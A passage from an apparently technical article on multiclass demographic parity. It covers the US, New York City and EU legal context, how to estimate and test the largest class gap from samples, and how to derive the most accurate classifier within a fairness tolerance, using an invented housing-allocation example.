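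US law also restricts how an employer can reach a chosen ε. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A company that used a different threshold for each group to bring its class gaps below an ε of 0.05 could therefore break the law. Replacing a test with one that predicts performance equally well and has smaller gaps carries less legal risk. But the Office of Legal Counsel considers even a neutral change to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.

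### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 is closer to a rule for decisions with several outcomes. It covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

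Under the city's rules, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. The ratio is a category's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any category. If the tool sorts candidates into several classes, such as leadership styles, the auditor must calculate separate ratios for each class. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each category that scores above the median.

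Suppose the two housing tools sorted job candidates instead. The lowest impact ratio in each class would be as follows.

| Lowest impact ratio | Refusal | Waiting list | Temporary place | Permanent place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tool 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Group A has the low ratio for refusals because group B has the higher refusal rate. A reader who assumes that a low ratio always indicates a disadvantage would draw the wrong conclusion, so the summary has to make clear which classes are unfavourable.

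The city requires these ratios but sets no minimum. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.25 can meet the audit requirement by publishing that figure, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The purpose is disclosure, and each reader has to decide what ratio is acceptable.

### European Union law

EU law prohibits indirect discrimination but does not define it numerically. As Grazioso and colleagues explain, it occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice would put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. This definition appears in separate directives on racial equality, equal treatment in employment, and equality between women and men at work. Because it covers disadvantage that a practice would cause, an auditor can assess a tool before it harms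 anyone.

A statistical gap can still shift the burden of proof. Under the directive on racial equality, a claimant can present facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the other side must then prove that it did not breach the principle of equal treatment. Suppose groups A and B were ethnic groups in a European city. An applicant from group B could point out that Tool 2 refuses 45% of that group and 30% of group A. If the court accepted this as sufficient, the housing office might respond that its tool ranks families by need, and would have to show that the ranking was an appropriate and necessary way to allocate homes. The court would decide whether the disadvantage was "particular" and whether the office had justified it. Whether the tool met a tolerance of 0.05 would not by itself determine whether it was lawful.

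The AI Act also requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit scoring, to examine their data for possible biases and take appropriate measures. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Act does not specify a metric, so a provider that adopts an ε of 0.05 has to justify both the number and the decision to measure bias by outcome rates.

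## Estimating the largest gap from a sample

A company that has chosen its outcomes and tolerance still has to measure the gap. The definition of U(g) uses probabilities, but an auditor sees only how many people received each outcome, and those counts vary by chance.

The housing tools' rates came from one batch of 1,000 applicants. The rates are exact for that batch, but if the office wants to know how a tool will treat next year's applicants, the batch is a sample and the gaps in it are estimates.

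### The estimate and its standard error

The usual method replaces each probability in U(g) with the share observed in the sample, which statisticians call a plug-in estimate:

Û(g) = max over k of |share of A in class k − share of B in class k|

Denis and colleagues compute this on a hold-out set of people whose data were not used to build the classifier. This matters because a classifier adjusted to have small gaps on its training data may have larger gaps on new people.

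The standard error of a class gap describes how much it typically varies from sample to sample. For a given class, each member of group A counts as 1 with probability p_A and as 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of p_A(1 − p_A). The group's share is the average over n_A people, so if their results are independent, its variance is p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A. The two groups are separate samples, so the variances of their shares add up:

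SE = √[ p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B ]

The standard error is √(0.20 × 0.80/600 + 0.05 × 0.95/400), or about 0.020, for Tool 2's permanent places and 0.031 for its refusals. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Both gaps are estimated at 0.15, so the true gap could plausibly be from 0.11 to 0.19 for permanent places and from 0.09 to 0.21 for refusals.

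Halving the standard error takes four times as many people. Adding people only to the larger group soon stops helping, because the smaller group's term in the formula stays the same. The formula is only approximate if the office has a fixed number of homes, since one applicant's success then lowers another's chances.

### Why the largest measured gap is too large

Each signed gap is correct on average over many samples, but the largest absolute gap is too high on average. If d̂ₖ is the measured gap for class k and dₖ the true one, then

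E[max |d̂ₖ|] ≥ max E|d̂ₖ| ≥ max |dₖ| = U(g)

The first inequality comes from choosing the maximum after seeing the data, which favours classes whose sample gaps are larger by chance. The second comes from taking absolute values. If the true gap is zero, positive and negative sample gaps cancel on average, but their absolute values have a positive average.

Suppose Tool 1's rates are its true long-run rates and the office draws many new batches of 600 and 400 applicants. The true score is 0.10. Each batch has four measured gaps scattered around 0.10, and the auditor keeps the largest, so the average score is about 0.126. More than half of the batches fail at a tolerance of 0.12, although the tool is ε-fair at that tolerance. Only two of Tool 2's true gaps are tied for largest, at 0.15, and its average score is about 0.163. These figures, like the others below, treat the measured gaps as normally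 distributed. The bias is close to zero if one true gap is far larger than the others and than its own standard error.

The bias is worse with smaller groups, because every standard error is larger, and with more groups, because the auditor picks the largest gap from more pairs. If every group has 100 people and a true rate of 25% for an outcome, the highest and lowest measured rates differ by an average of 0.049 with two groups and 0.133 with ten.

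More classes also mean more gaps that could be large by chance, but splitting a class lowers its rate and therefore its standard error. With two groups of 100 people, exact parity and equally likely outcomes, the average measured score is 0.056 for two outcomes, 0.085 for four, about 0.08 for ten and about 0.07 for twenty. The bias stops growing in absolute terms, but with twenty outcomes it exceeds the 5% rate of each outcome.

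Repeating an experiment makes the average estimate more precise but does not remove the bias. Denis and colleagues ran 30 repetitions of their tests on artificial data, with six equally likely classes and a hold-out set of 1,000 people. If the two groups were equally large, even an exactly fair classifier would have an average estimated gap of about 0.04 instead of zero.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that summaries of differences between groups have the same problem. They simulated 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups and calculated six summaries, including the largest difference and the mean absolute deviation. All six were too high on average, and the bias grew with the number of groups. A company that compared disparities across 15 age groups and 40 language groups could conclude that language was the greater problem even if the true disparities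 were identical.

### An example with no true gap

Suppose a tool gives each of four outcomes to 25% of each group in the long run, and an auditor samples 100 people from each group. The standard error of each class gap is √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75/100), or 0.061. A single gap would stay within 1.96 standard errors, or 0.12, in 95% of samples. But the auditor looks at four gaps, and the chance that at least one exceeds 0.12 could be as high as 20%.

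A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. Each gap then gets an error rate of 5%/4 = 1.25%, which corresponds to 2.50 standard errors. A measured gap of up to about 0.15 is therefore compatible with no true gap.

| People per group | Standard error of each gap | Average largest gap | Limit with Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.061 | 0.085 | 0.15 |
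| 1,000 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.048 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.015 |

The auditor would need about 940 people in each group to lower the limit to 0.05. With 100 people per group, the measured gap would often fall below the limit even if the true gap were 0.15, so a measured gap below the limit does not prove parity.

### Averaging over folds

The same bias explains a result that Grazioso and colleagues attribute to one-versus-rest reductions. They compared four groups in their student data, one for each combination of gender and international status. The native score, or largest class gap, was 0.4837. The one-versus-rest gaps from the same model were 0.3922 for dropping out, 0.2664 for still being enrolled and 0.4140 for graduating.

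As with international status alone, the difference (here 0.07) comes from averaging over the ten folds. The native score is the average of ten maxima, while 0.4140 is the maximum of three averages. An average of maxima can't be lower than the maximum of the averages, and it is higher whenever the class with the largest gap changes from fold to fold.

An invented example with two groups and two equally large folds shows the effect.

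| | Dropout | Enrolled | Graduate | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold 1 | +0.50 | −0.20 | −0.30 | 0.50 |
| Fold 2 | +0.30 | +0.20 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average of the absolute gaps | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Both folds together | +0.40 | 0 | −0.40 | 0.40 |

The native score would be 0.50 and the highest one-versus-rest average 0.40, although no disparity is hidden. Averages for a single class can also be too high. In the column for enrolled students, the two folds have opposite gaps that cancel when combined, but their absolute values average 0.20.

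In the student data, the discrepancy is larger where the smallest group is smaller.

| Groups compared | Smallest group's share of students | Native score | Highest one-versus-rest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 35.17% | 0.2345 | 0.2345 |
| International status | 2.49% | 0.1719 | 0.1366 |
| Gender by international status | 0.68% | 0.4837 | 0.4140 |

International men make up only 0.68% of the students. In a data set of 5,000, that would be 34 people, or three or four per fold. If the model predicted graduation for half of such men in the long run, the predicted graduation rate in a random group of three would differ from 50% by 25 percentage points on average. Much of the 0.4837 could therefore be noise, though there may also be a real disparity.

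Grazioso and colleagues also tried adding synthetic records for small groups. This can't make the measured gaps more precise, because they added the records only to the training folds and the test folds stayed small. With these records, the native score was 0.4359 and the highest one-versus-rest average was 0.3579.

It would be better to combine the test predictions from all ten folds and calculate the gaps once. Each student is in exactly one test fold, so this counts every student once. Like the average over folds, it mixes the predictions of ten slightly different models. With 34 international men and a rate near 50%, the standard error would still be at least 0.086, so the result would need a confidence interval.

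### Confidence intervals and permutation tests

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues for reporting confidence intervals instead of single estimates, especially for small groups. Bayesian models are an alternative that may estimate a gap more accurately, but according to the paper, they don't support the same statistical and ethical assessment as a confidence interval.

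For the largest class gap, the intervals have to hold for all classes at once. With four classes, the auditor can extend each interval by 2.50 standard errors instead of 1.96. The interval for U(g) then runs from the largest lower limit to the largest upper limit, ignoring signs. On the original 1,000 applicants, this gives about 0.045 to 0.177 for Tool 1 and 0.101 to 0.228 for Tool 2. Both intervals contain 0.12, so the auditor can't tell from this sample whether either tool is ε-fair at that tolerance.

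A permutation test avoids the correction by simulating exact parity. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues describe the general procedure in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020). To apply it to the largest gap, the auditor keeps everyone's outcome but shuffles the group labels at random, recalculates the largest gap, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one. In the example with 100 people per group, more than a tenth of the shuffles would produce a gap of at least 0.13, so a measured gap of 0.13 would be weak evidence against parity. The test accounts for the auditor's selection of the largest gap because the auditor makes the same selection in every shuffle.

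The test is exact if both groups have the same distribution under the hypothesis. DiCiccio and colleagues point out that this holds when comparing proportions, because a proportion determines the distribution of a yes-or-no result. The argument extends to several outcomes, since the K rates determine the distribution of the decision. It fails for many other fairness measures, because two groups can have equal false negative rates, for example, but differ in how many people truly belong to the positive class. For such measures, DiCiccio and colleagues divide the difference by its estimated standard error before shuffling, which makes the test valid in large samples.

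### Correcting the bias

Lum and colleagues replace the maximum with the variance of the groups' rates, because the variance's bias has a simple formula. On average, the measured variance exceeds the true variance by the mean of the groups' squared standard errors, so subtracting an estimate of that mean removes the bias. The maximum has no such simple correction, because its bias depends on the unknown true gaps.

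The same idea works for the root mean square of the class gaps. A squared measured gap is too high on average by its squared standard error, so an auditor can subtract an estimate of that amount from each squared gap before averaging. If the corrected average falls below zero, auditors usually report zero. Like any average, the result can be small even when one outcome has a severe gap.

The bootstrap, a common way to get confidence intervals, can reintroduce the bias. It draws new samples with replacement from the observed data and recalculates the measure for each one. Each new sample contains the chance variation of the original data plus variation from the resampling. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true rates, and the ordinary 95% bootstrap interval missed the true variance in all 1,000 trials, even when they applied the simple correction to each new sample. Their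 "double-corrected" version subtracts both sources of variation. Its intervals contained the true variance in more than 99% of trials when the true rates were identical and in 93% to 95% when they differed.

An ordinary bootstrap interval for the largest gap has a similar defect. Even at exact parity, nearly every resample has a positive gap, so the interval excludes zero.

The correction also changed a conclusion about real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on the Adult census data and compared the share of high earners it identified (its true positive rate) across racial and age groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated a clear disparity, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

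### Small groups and many groups

Some auditors leave out groups below a minimum size. Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, restricted their audit of housing predictions to broad categories of race and gender to avoid unstable estimates. But their test set was only 15% of 471 clients, or roughly 71 people. With about four men for every woman, about 14 of them would be women. For an outcome with a rate of 25%, the women's gap from the overall rate would have a standard error of about 0.10. The largest gaps reported for the different models range from 0.074 to 0.147, so chance could account for much of the variation.

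A minimum group size makes the published figures more stable but removes some people from the audit. Lum and colleagues warn that this can further marginalise already marginalised groups. An auditor can instead publish a small group's counts with a wide interval, so readers know the data are inconclusive.

Combining ten yes-or-no characteristics produces 1,024 groups, many of them small. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, prove that a reliable test of the largest gap needs a random sample that grows at least in proportion to the number of groups. They propose testing conditional value-at-risk instead, which averages the gaps over a chosen share of the worst-off groups. The required sample then grows at most with the square root of the number of groups, which is 32 for 1,024 groups. This makes large audits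 more practical, but a severe gap in one small group can have little effect on the average.

Other methods keep the groups separate. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses a bootstrap to calculate lower limits that hold for all groups at once in large samples, so an auditor can search for the worst group and still rely on its limit. If the groups do not overlap, an auditor can instead control the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. This finds more real violations than a Bonferroni correction, but some of the flagged groups may be within the tolerance.

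### Testing for no gap and showing that a gap is below ε

A test of exact parity can't establish whether a tool is ε-fair. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) explains that such a test will flag trivial gaps in a large data set and miss serious ones in a small data set. With a million people per group, a gap of 0.003 would be clear evidence against exact parity but well within a tolerance of 0.05.

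Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, instead test whether a gap exceeds the tolerance ε. They calculate a lower confidence limit for a gap in a direction chosen in advance. If the limit is above ε, the auditor can certify a violation. If it is between zero and ε, there is evidence of a gap but not of a violation. If it is zero, the data do not establish a gap in that direction. For the largest class gap, the auditor must also correct for testing several classes.

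This procedure treats a tool as compliant unless the data show otherwise, as does the test of the range from −ε to ε in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026). A company could therefore avoid a finding of violation by supplying too little data. Tang and colleagues offer a more sensitive version for early warnings, which misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms near the tolerance.

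In equivalence testing, the auditor presumes that a tool's gap is too large and passes the tool only if the data show that the gap is within the tolerance ε. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* recommends this approach. To test the largest class gap, the auditor can add 1.645 standard errors to each class's absolute gap and check that every result is below ε. This needs no Bonferroni correction, because every class has to pass. If a class has a true gap of ε or more, its chance of passing is at most about 5%, so the tool's chance is also at most about 5%.

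The table shows the results of these tests for the housing tools at a tolerance of 0.12, first with the original 1,000 applicants and then with 10,000 applicants and the same rates.

| Do the data show... | Tool 1, 1,000 | Tool 1, 10,000 | Tool 2, 1,000 | Tool 2, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| that there is a gap? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| that the largest gap is above 0.12? | No | No | No | Yes |
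| that the largest gap is below 0.12? | No | Yes | No | No |

With 1,000 applicants, neither tool is found in violation, but both fail the equivalence test, so the verdict depends entirely on whether a violation or compliance has to be proved. Equivalence testing gives companies a reason to collect enough data, but it can be impossible to pass when a group is small. In the example with four equally likely outcomes and 100 people per group, 1.645 standard errors come to 0.10, so a tool could not pass at a tolerance of 0.05 even if all its measured gaps were zero.

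## The most accurate classifier within the limit

An office whose tool exceeds the tolerance needs a different tool. Many would meet the tolerance, including one that refuses everyone. Denis and colleagues look for the ε-fair classifier that makes the fewest errors. Their solution starts from the true probability of each outcome for each person, which an office has to estimate in practice.

### The problem

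Let X stand for a person's features, S for the group (1 for group A, −1 for group B) and Y for the class the person truly belongs to. In the housing example, Y might be the outcome an experienced caseworker would choose after a full review. The problem is to find the classifier g that will

minimise R(g) = P(g(X, S) ≠ Y) subject to U(g) ≤ ε

where R(g) is the error rate and U(g) the largest class gap.

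Let p_k(x, s) be the probability that a person with features x in group s belongs to class k. Without the limit, the most accurate classifier is the Bayes classifier, which gives each person their most probable class. If an applicant has a 50% chance of belonging in refusal, 30% on the waiting list and 20% in a temporary place, the Bayes classifier assigns refusal. It will be wrong half the time for such applicants, but any other choice would be wrong more often.

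The limit complicates matters because an outcome rate depends on everyone in the group, so nobody can settle one applicant's outcome without considering the others. The maximum and the absolute values in U(g) are also awkward to work with, but the single limit on U(g) is equivalent to two conditions for each class k:

P(g = k | S = 1) − P(g = k | S = −1) ≤ ε
P(g = k | S = −1) − P(g = k | S = 1) ≤ ε

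That makes 2K conditions, or eight for the housing tools. Each is linear in the outcome rates.

### Deriving the rule

The standard way to solve such a problem is to replace each condition with a price, known as a Lagrange multiplier. Let d_k be the signed gap for class k (group A's rate minus group B's). The price λ_k(1) applies to group A's lead in class k, and λ_k(2) to group B's lead. Neither can be negative. Adding the charges to the error rate gives the Lagrangian:

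L(g) = R(g) + Σ_k λ_k(1) (d_k − ε) + Σ_k λ_k(2) (−d_k − ε)

A classifier pays for any lead above ε and earns a credit for any lead below it.

The next step is to rewrite L(g) as an average over people. Let π_s be group s's share of all applicants, and let β_k = λ_k(1) − λ_k(2). A person placed in class k is in the right class with probability p_k(x, s), so the error rate is 1 minus the average of these probabilities. The gap terms add up to the average β of the classes that group A receives, minus the same average for group B. Together,

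L(g) = 1 − Σ_s E_s[π_s p_g(X, s) − sβ_g] − ε Σ_k (λ_k(1) + λ_k(2))

where E_s is the average over group s, and the subscript g stands for the class that g gives the person. The last term does not depend on the classifier, and the expression in square brackets concerns one person at a time. For given prices, the best classifier therefore gives each person the class with the highest value of

π_s p_k(x, s) − s(λ_k(1) − λ_k(2))

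The first part of this rule, from Denis and colleagues, is the probability of being right, weighted by the group's share of applicants. The second part is a correction for the class. The factor s reverses the correction's sign between the groups, so a correction that makes permanent places harder to get in group A makes them easier to get in group B.

Suppose two housing applicants, one from group A and one from group B, have the same probabilities for all four classes. Group A makes up 60% of applicants and group B 40%. The corrections in this example are invented.

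| | Refusal | Waiting list | Temporary place | Permanent place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, both applicants | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Correction β_k | −0.02 | 0 | 0 | +0.02 |
| Score in group A: 0.6 p_k − β_k | **0.224** | 0.084 | 0.132 | 0.160 |
| Score in group B: 0.4 p_k + β_k | 0.116 | 0.056 | 0.088 | **0.140** |

The Bayes classifier would refuse both applicants. The corrected rule still refuses the one from group A but gives the one from group B a permanent place.

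### Setting the prices

The right prices are those that minimise

H(β) = Σ_s E_s[max over k of (π_s p_k(X, s) − sβ_k)] + ε Σ_k |β_k|

*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) gives this version, with one correction per class instead of two penalties. One correction is enough because groups A and B cannot each receive a class more often than the other, so a class never needs both penalties at once.

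Raising β_k slightly from 0 lowers the first term of H at a rate of d_k and raises the second at a rate of ε, so it reduces H only if group A's lead in class k is greater than ε. The lead shrinks as β_k rises, and H stops falling when the lead reaches ε. The same argument with the signs reversed covers a lead for group B. At the minimum, a class has a positive correction only if its gap is exactly +ε and a negative one only if its gap is exactly −ε, so a class whose gap lies strictly between the two has no correction.

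This property also proves that the rule is optimal. Each price is either zero or multiplies a bracket that is zero, so for the corrected classifier, g*, the Lagrangian equals the error rate. For any other ε-fair classifier g, the brackets are zero or negative, so L(g) is at most R(g). Since g* has the lowest Lagrangian of all,

R(g) ≥ L(g) ≥ L(g*) = R(g*)

The argument requires that ties have probability zero. Denis and colleagues assume that within each group, the difference between the probabilities of any two classes varies continuously, so that no noticeable share of people has exactly the same difference. A printed table of points would break this condition. If 20% of group A have identical probabilities and are the next to lose their permanent places as the correction rises, they all switch at once, and the gap jumps from 0.12 to −0.08 without ever equaling the limit of 0.05.

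Splitting the tied people at random solves this. Moving 35% of them would lower the gap by 0.07, to exactly 0.05. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* and Zhang and colleagues both give optimal rules of this kind that work without the no-ties condition. But under such a rule, two applicants from the same group with the same features can get different outcomes by chance.

### An example with two outcomes

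For a yes-or-no decision, the rule reduces to a threshold for each group. Write p for the probability that "yes" is the right answer. The rule accepts a person if π_s p − sβ₁ is at least π_s(1 − p) − sβ₀, which rearranges to

p ≥ 1/2 + sβ / (2π_s), with β = β₁ − β₀

Suppose groups A and B are equally large, with p spread evenly between 0 and 1 in group A and between 0 and 0.8 in group B. The Bayes classifier accepts everyone with p above 0.5, which is 50% of group A and 37.5% of group B, so the gap is 0.125. Because the groups are equally large, the thresholds move by the same amount, to 0.5 + β for group A and 0.5 − β for group B. Group A's acceptance rate falls to 0.5 − β and group B's rises to 0.375 + 1.25β, so the gap becomes 0.125 − 2.25β. Setting this gap equal to ε gives β.

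| Tolerance ε | Threshold, A | Threshold, B | Accepted, A | Accepted, B | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 or more | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 26.88% |
| 0.05 | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.417 | 27.00% |
| 0 | 0.556 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 27.22% |

A tolerance of 0.05 adds about 0.13 percentage points to the error rate, and exact parity adds about 0.35 points. The increase is small because the rule changes the least certain decisions first. Refusing someone who has a 52% chance of deserving a yes, instead of accepting them, raises the chance of error from 48% to 52%, or only 4 points. Later changes involve clearer cases and add more error. Here the added error is (0.125 − ε)² / 4.5, so closing the first 60% of the gap adds only 36% of the error that closing all of it would add.

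Accuracy falls only slightly here because, in the invented figures, the groups start fairly close together and many people have probabilities near 0.5. If most applicants were clear cases, the rule would have to overturn some of those decisions, and accuracy would fall more. The changes also affect more people than a reader might guess from the error rate. For every 1,000 people in each group, 56 in group A lose the favourable outcome under exact parity and 69 in group B gain it.

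The multiplier β measures how much the error rate rises as the limit tightens. At ε = 0.05, β is 0.033, so lowering the tolerance by one percentage point would add roughly 0.033 percentage points to the error rate. An office could use this figure to discuss its tolerance, but it would still have to decide how many more errors to accept for a smaller gap.

Group size matters too, because the correction in the threshold formula is divided by π_s. If group B made up 10% of applicants, exact parity would move its threshold from 0.5 to 0.408 and group A's to 0.510, and both groups would have an acceptance rate of about 49%. If instead group A made up 10%, both rates would be about 39%. Changing the decisions for a given share of a small group causes fewer errors overall than changing them for the same share of a large one, so the small group's threshold moves more, whether that raises or lowers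 its acceptance rate.

### What the maximum does to the solution

If the Bayes classifier is already ε-fair, the rule leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, as Denis and colleagues prove, the largest gap of the optimal classifier is exactly ε. An office that adopts a tolerance of 0.05 should therefore expect a gap of 0.05, not a smaller one. Reducing the gap further would increase errors, and the problem only requires that the gap not exceed ε.

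The rule also leaves gaps smaller than the tolerance uncorrected. Suppose Tool 1, with its four gaps of 0.10, were the Bayes classifier for its data. At a tolerance of 0.12, the rule would change nothing, although group A gets places of some kind at twice group B's rate.

The most accurate classifier within the limit can even widen a gap that was already within it. Suppose the limit is 0.10 and the Bayes classifier has gaps of +0.15 for permanent places, +0.08 for temporary places, −0.08 for the waiting list and −0.15 for refusals. Suppose also that borderline applicants are always between two neighbouring outcomes. Group A members who lose a permanent place then get a temporary one, and group B members who gain a permanent place give up a temporary one. Correcting permanent places alone would raise the gap for temporary places from 0.08 to 0.13, so temporary places need a correction too.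 Likewise, correcting refusals alone would move the waiting-list gap from −0.08 to −0.13. After all the corrections, the gaps are +0.10, +0.10, −0.10 and −0.10, so the largest gap has shrunk from 0.15 to 0.10 while the two middle gaps have grown from 0.08 to 0.10.

The total variation distance in this example still falls, from 0.23 to 0.20. In general, the rule cannot raise it above the Bayes classifier's level, because every change of outcome shifts some of group A's lead from a class with a higher β to one with a lower β. This spreads existing leads over more classes without adding to their total.

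If the limit applied to the sum of the absolute gaps, every class with a remaining gap would have a correction of the same size, however small its gap. When the limit applies to the largest gap, only classes whose gap is at the limit have corrections, and those corrections can differ in size.

### More than two groups

With several groups, the number of conditions grows quickly. Comparing three groups by pairs over four classes takes 24 conditions instead of eight. Xian, Yin and Zhao describe the solution for any number of groups in another way, as an optimal-transport problem. For exact parity, the lowest possible error rate is

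R_min = min over q of Σ_a π_a T(μ_a, q)

Here q is a list of K outcome rates that all groups must share, and μ_a describes how the people in group a are distributed over the possible lists of probabilities (p₁, …, p_K). If a person is placed in class k, the chance of error is 1 − p_k. T(μ_a, q) is the lowest average chance of error when everyone in group a is placed so that the group has exactly the rates in q. The formula adds up these averages, weighted by group size, and minimises the total over q. Mathematicians call the best q a Wasserstein barycentre, a kind of average of the groups' distributions.

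The example with two outcomes shows how this works. The only choice in q is the common acceptance rate.

| Common acceptance rate | Error rate, A | Error rate, B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 (group B's original rate) | 26.6% | 28.8% | 27.7% |
| 0.444 | 25.3% | 29.1% | 27.2% |
| 0.500 (group A's original rate) | 25.0% | 30.0% | 27.5% |

Moving both groups to a rate between their own loses less accuracy than moving either group to the other's rate. When the tolerance ε is positive, each group can have its own rates, as long as no two groups differ by more than ε on any class.

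Dentcheva and Tian call optimal transport the most unified treatment they have found of decisions with many classes and groups. It gives a lower limit on the error of any method that meets the parity requirement on the same data, so a researcher can tell whether a fair model's errors come from that requirement or from a poor method. But the formula only counts errors, so it would give a common rate of 0.444 even if the office had enough homes to bring both groups to 0.500, or if a wrongful refusal did far more harm than a wrongful acceptance.

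### Using group membership at decision time

Applying Denis and colleagues' rule requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision. The rule uses it to predict the true class, weight that prediction and choose the direction of the correction. This is why two applicants in the housing example get opposite results despite having identical probabilities. Many people would call that discrimination, since the applicant from group A would have a home if she belonged to group B. The law may also forbid using group membership this way, as US employment law does for test scores.

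Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that using the group during training but hiding it from the finished classifier often makes matters worse. If the other features reveal a person's group, a powerful enough model can infer it and still treat the groups differently. If they reveal it only partly, the model favours people who resemble the disadvantaged group, whether or not they belong to it.

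Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with simulated hiring data. Employers had hired on experience alone, and women averaged 5 years of experience and men 11. Women also had longer hair, which had not affected hiring. A method without access to applicants' sex brought the hiring rates almost level by favoring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience whom the old process would have hired, and it helped some long-haired men.

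They found the same pattern in the records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme at a US university, after relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected to imitate past bias. The group-blind method turned 43 admissions into rejections, including those of five women. It raised the ratio of women's to men's admission rates from 71.4% to at most 77.6%. Separate thresholds for women and men raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to about 100% with a further loss of accuracy of less than 1%.

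Separate thresholds for each group are at least as accurate as any group-blind rule with the same acceptance rates. If a certain share of a group is to receive a yes, it is most accurate to accept the people with the highest probabilities, and a threshold for that group selects exactly those people. Separate thresholds also preserve the ranking within each group. With more than two classes, the choice between any two of them still depends on whether the difference in their probabilities exceeds a cut-off that is the same for everyone in the group.

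Even the best group-blind rule relies on guessing. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the score for class k is

P(Y = k | x) + Σ_a λ_{k,a} [1 − P(group a | x) / π_a]

where λ_{k,a} is now a correction for class k and group a, and can be negative. The correction depends on how much a person's features raise or lower the chance of belonging to each group. Suppose group B makes up 40% of all applicants but 80% of those with a certain set of features, such as an address in a particular district. An applicant from group A with those features then gets the same correction as one from group B. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *Optimal Group Fair Classifiers from Linear Post-Processing*, describe both kinds of rule with one formula, in which the correction depends on either actual or predicted membership. For yes-or-no decisions, Yang, Huang and Chang (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple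 Sensitive Features*, find that the optimal threshold is constant within each group if the classifier can use membership, but varies from person to person if it cannot.

Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove that optimal group-blind predictions of a number, such as a salary, also rely on an estimate of the person's group. They regard this as indirect unequal treatment. In yes-or-no decisions, it can also cause a candidate to be rejected under a lenient standard but accepted under a stricter one that fewer people pass. They still consider group-blind rules important, because the law may prohibit using group membership or an organisation may not have the data.

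The reply by Lipton and colleagues is convincing against anyone who wants equal rates but objects to using group membership to achieve them. It is much weaker against someone who would rather accept the gap than treat two similar applicants differently, because Lipton and colleagues compare only ways of reducing the gap. They acknowledge that separate treatment may correct for past discrimination in some settings and be discrimination in others. They also point out that their proof assumes complete knowledge of the probabilities, which no office has.

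## Learning an ε-fair classifier from data

An office has to estimate each applicant's probabilities from past cases and then find the corrections that bring the largest class gap down to ε. Poor probability estimates make the decisions less accurate, and poor corrections can leave the gap above ε. Denis and colleagues use separate data for the two tasks.

The method is a form of post-processing, so it changes a trained model's decisions without retraining it. Other methods act earlier; *A Reduction to Binary Approach for Debiasing Multiclass Datasets*, for example, changes the training labels. Post-processing suits an office that bought its model from a vendor or can't afford to train it again.

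### The algorithm

The office needs two sets of records. The first lists each past applicant's features, group and true class. The second lists only features and groups. These unlabelled records are usually cheaper because no caseworker has to review the files.

The office first trains a model on the labelled records. It can use any model that returns a probability for each class, such as a random forest or a logistic regression.

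It then adds a tiny random number to every probability, which Denis and colleagues draw uniformly between 0 and 0.00001. This noise breaks ties, which are common with some models. A forest of 100 fully grown trees, for instance, returns probabilities in steps of 0.01, so many applicants have identical ones. In the earlier example, the tied applicants made up 20% of group A and all switched outcomes together. With noise, their scores differ slightly, so a cut-off can fall among them and move only 35% of them, or 7% of the group, which is enough to meet the limit. But chance decides who moves, so the same applicant could get different outcomes if the office ran the tool twice, unless it stored the random numbers with the file.

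Next, the office runs the model on the unlabelled records. It counts the groups to estimate their shares π_s and finds the corrections β₁, …, β_K that minimise

Ĥ(β) = Σ_s (1/N_s) Σ_i max over k of [π_s p_k(X_i, s) − sβ_k] + ε Σ_k |β_k|

where N_s is the number of unlabelled people in group s, the sum over i runs over those people, and p_k is the model's estimate with the noise added. This is the function H from the previous section, with averages over a sample instead of the whole population. It contains no true labels.

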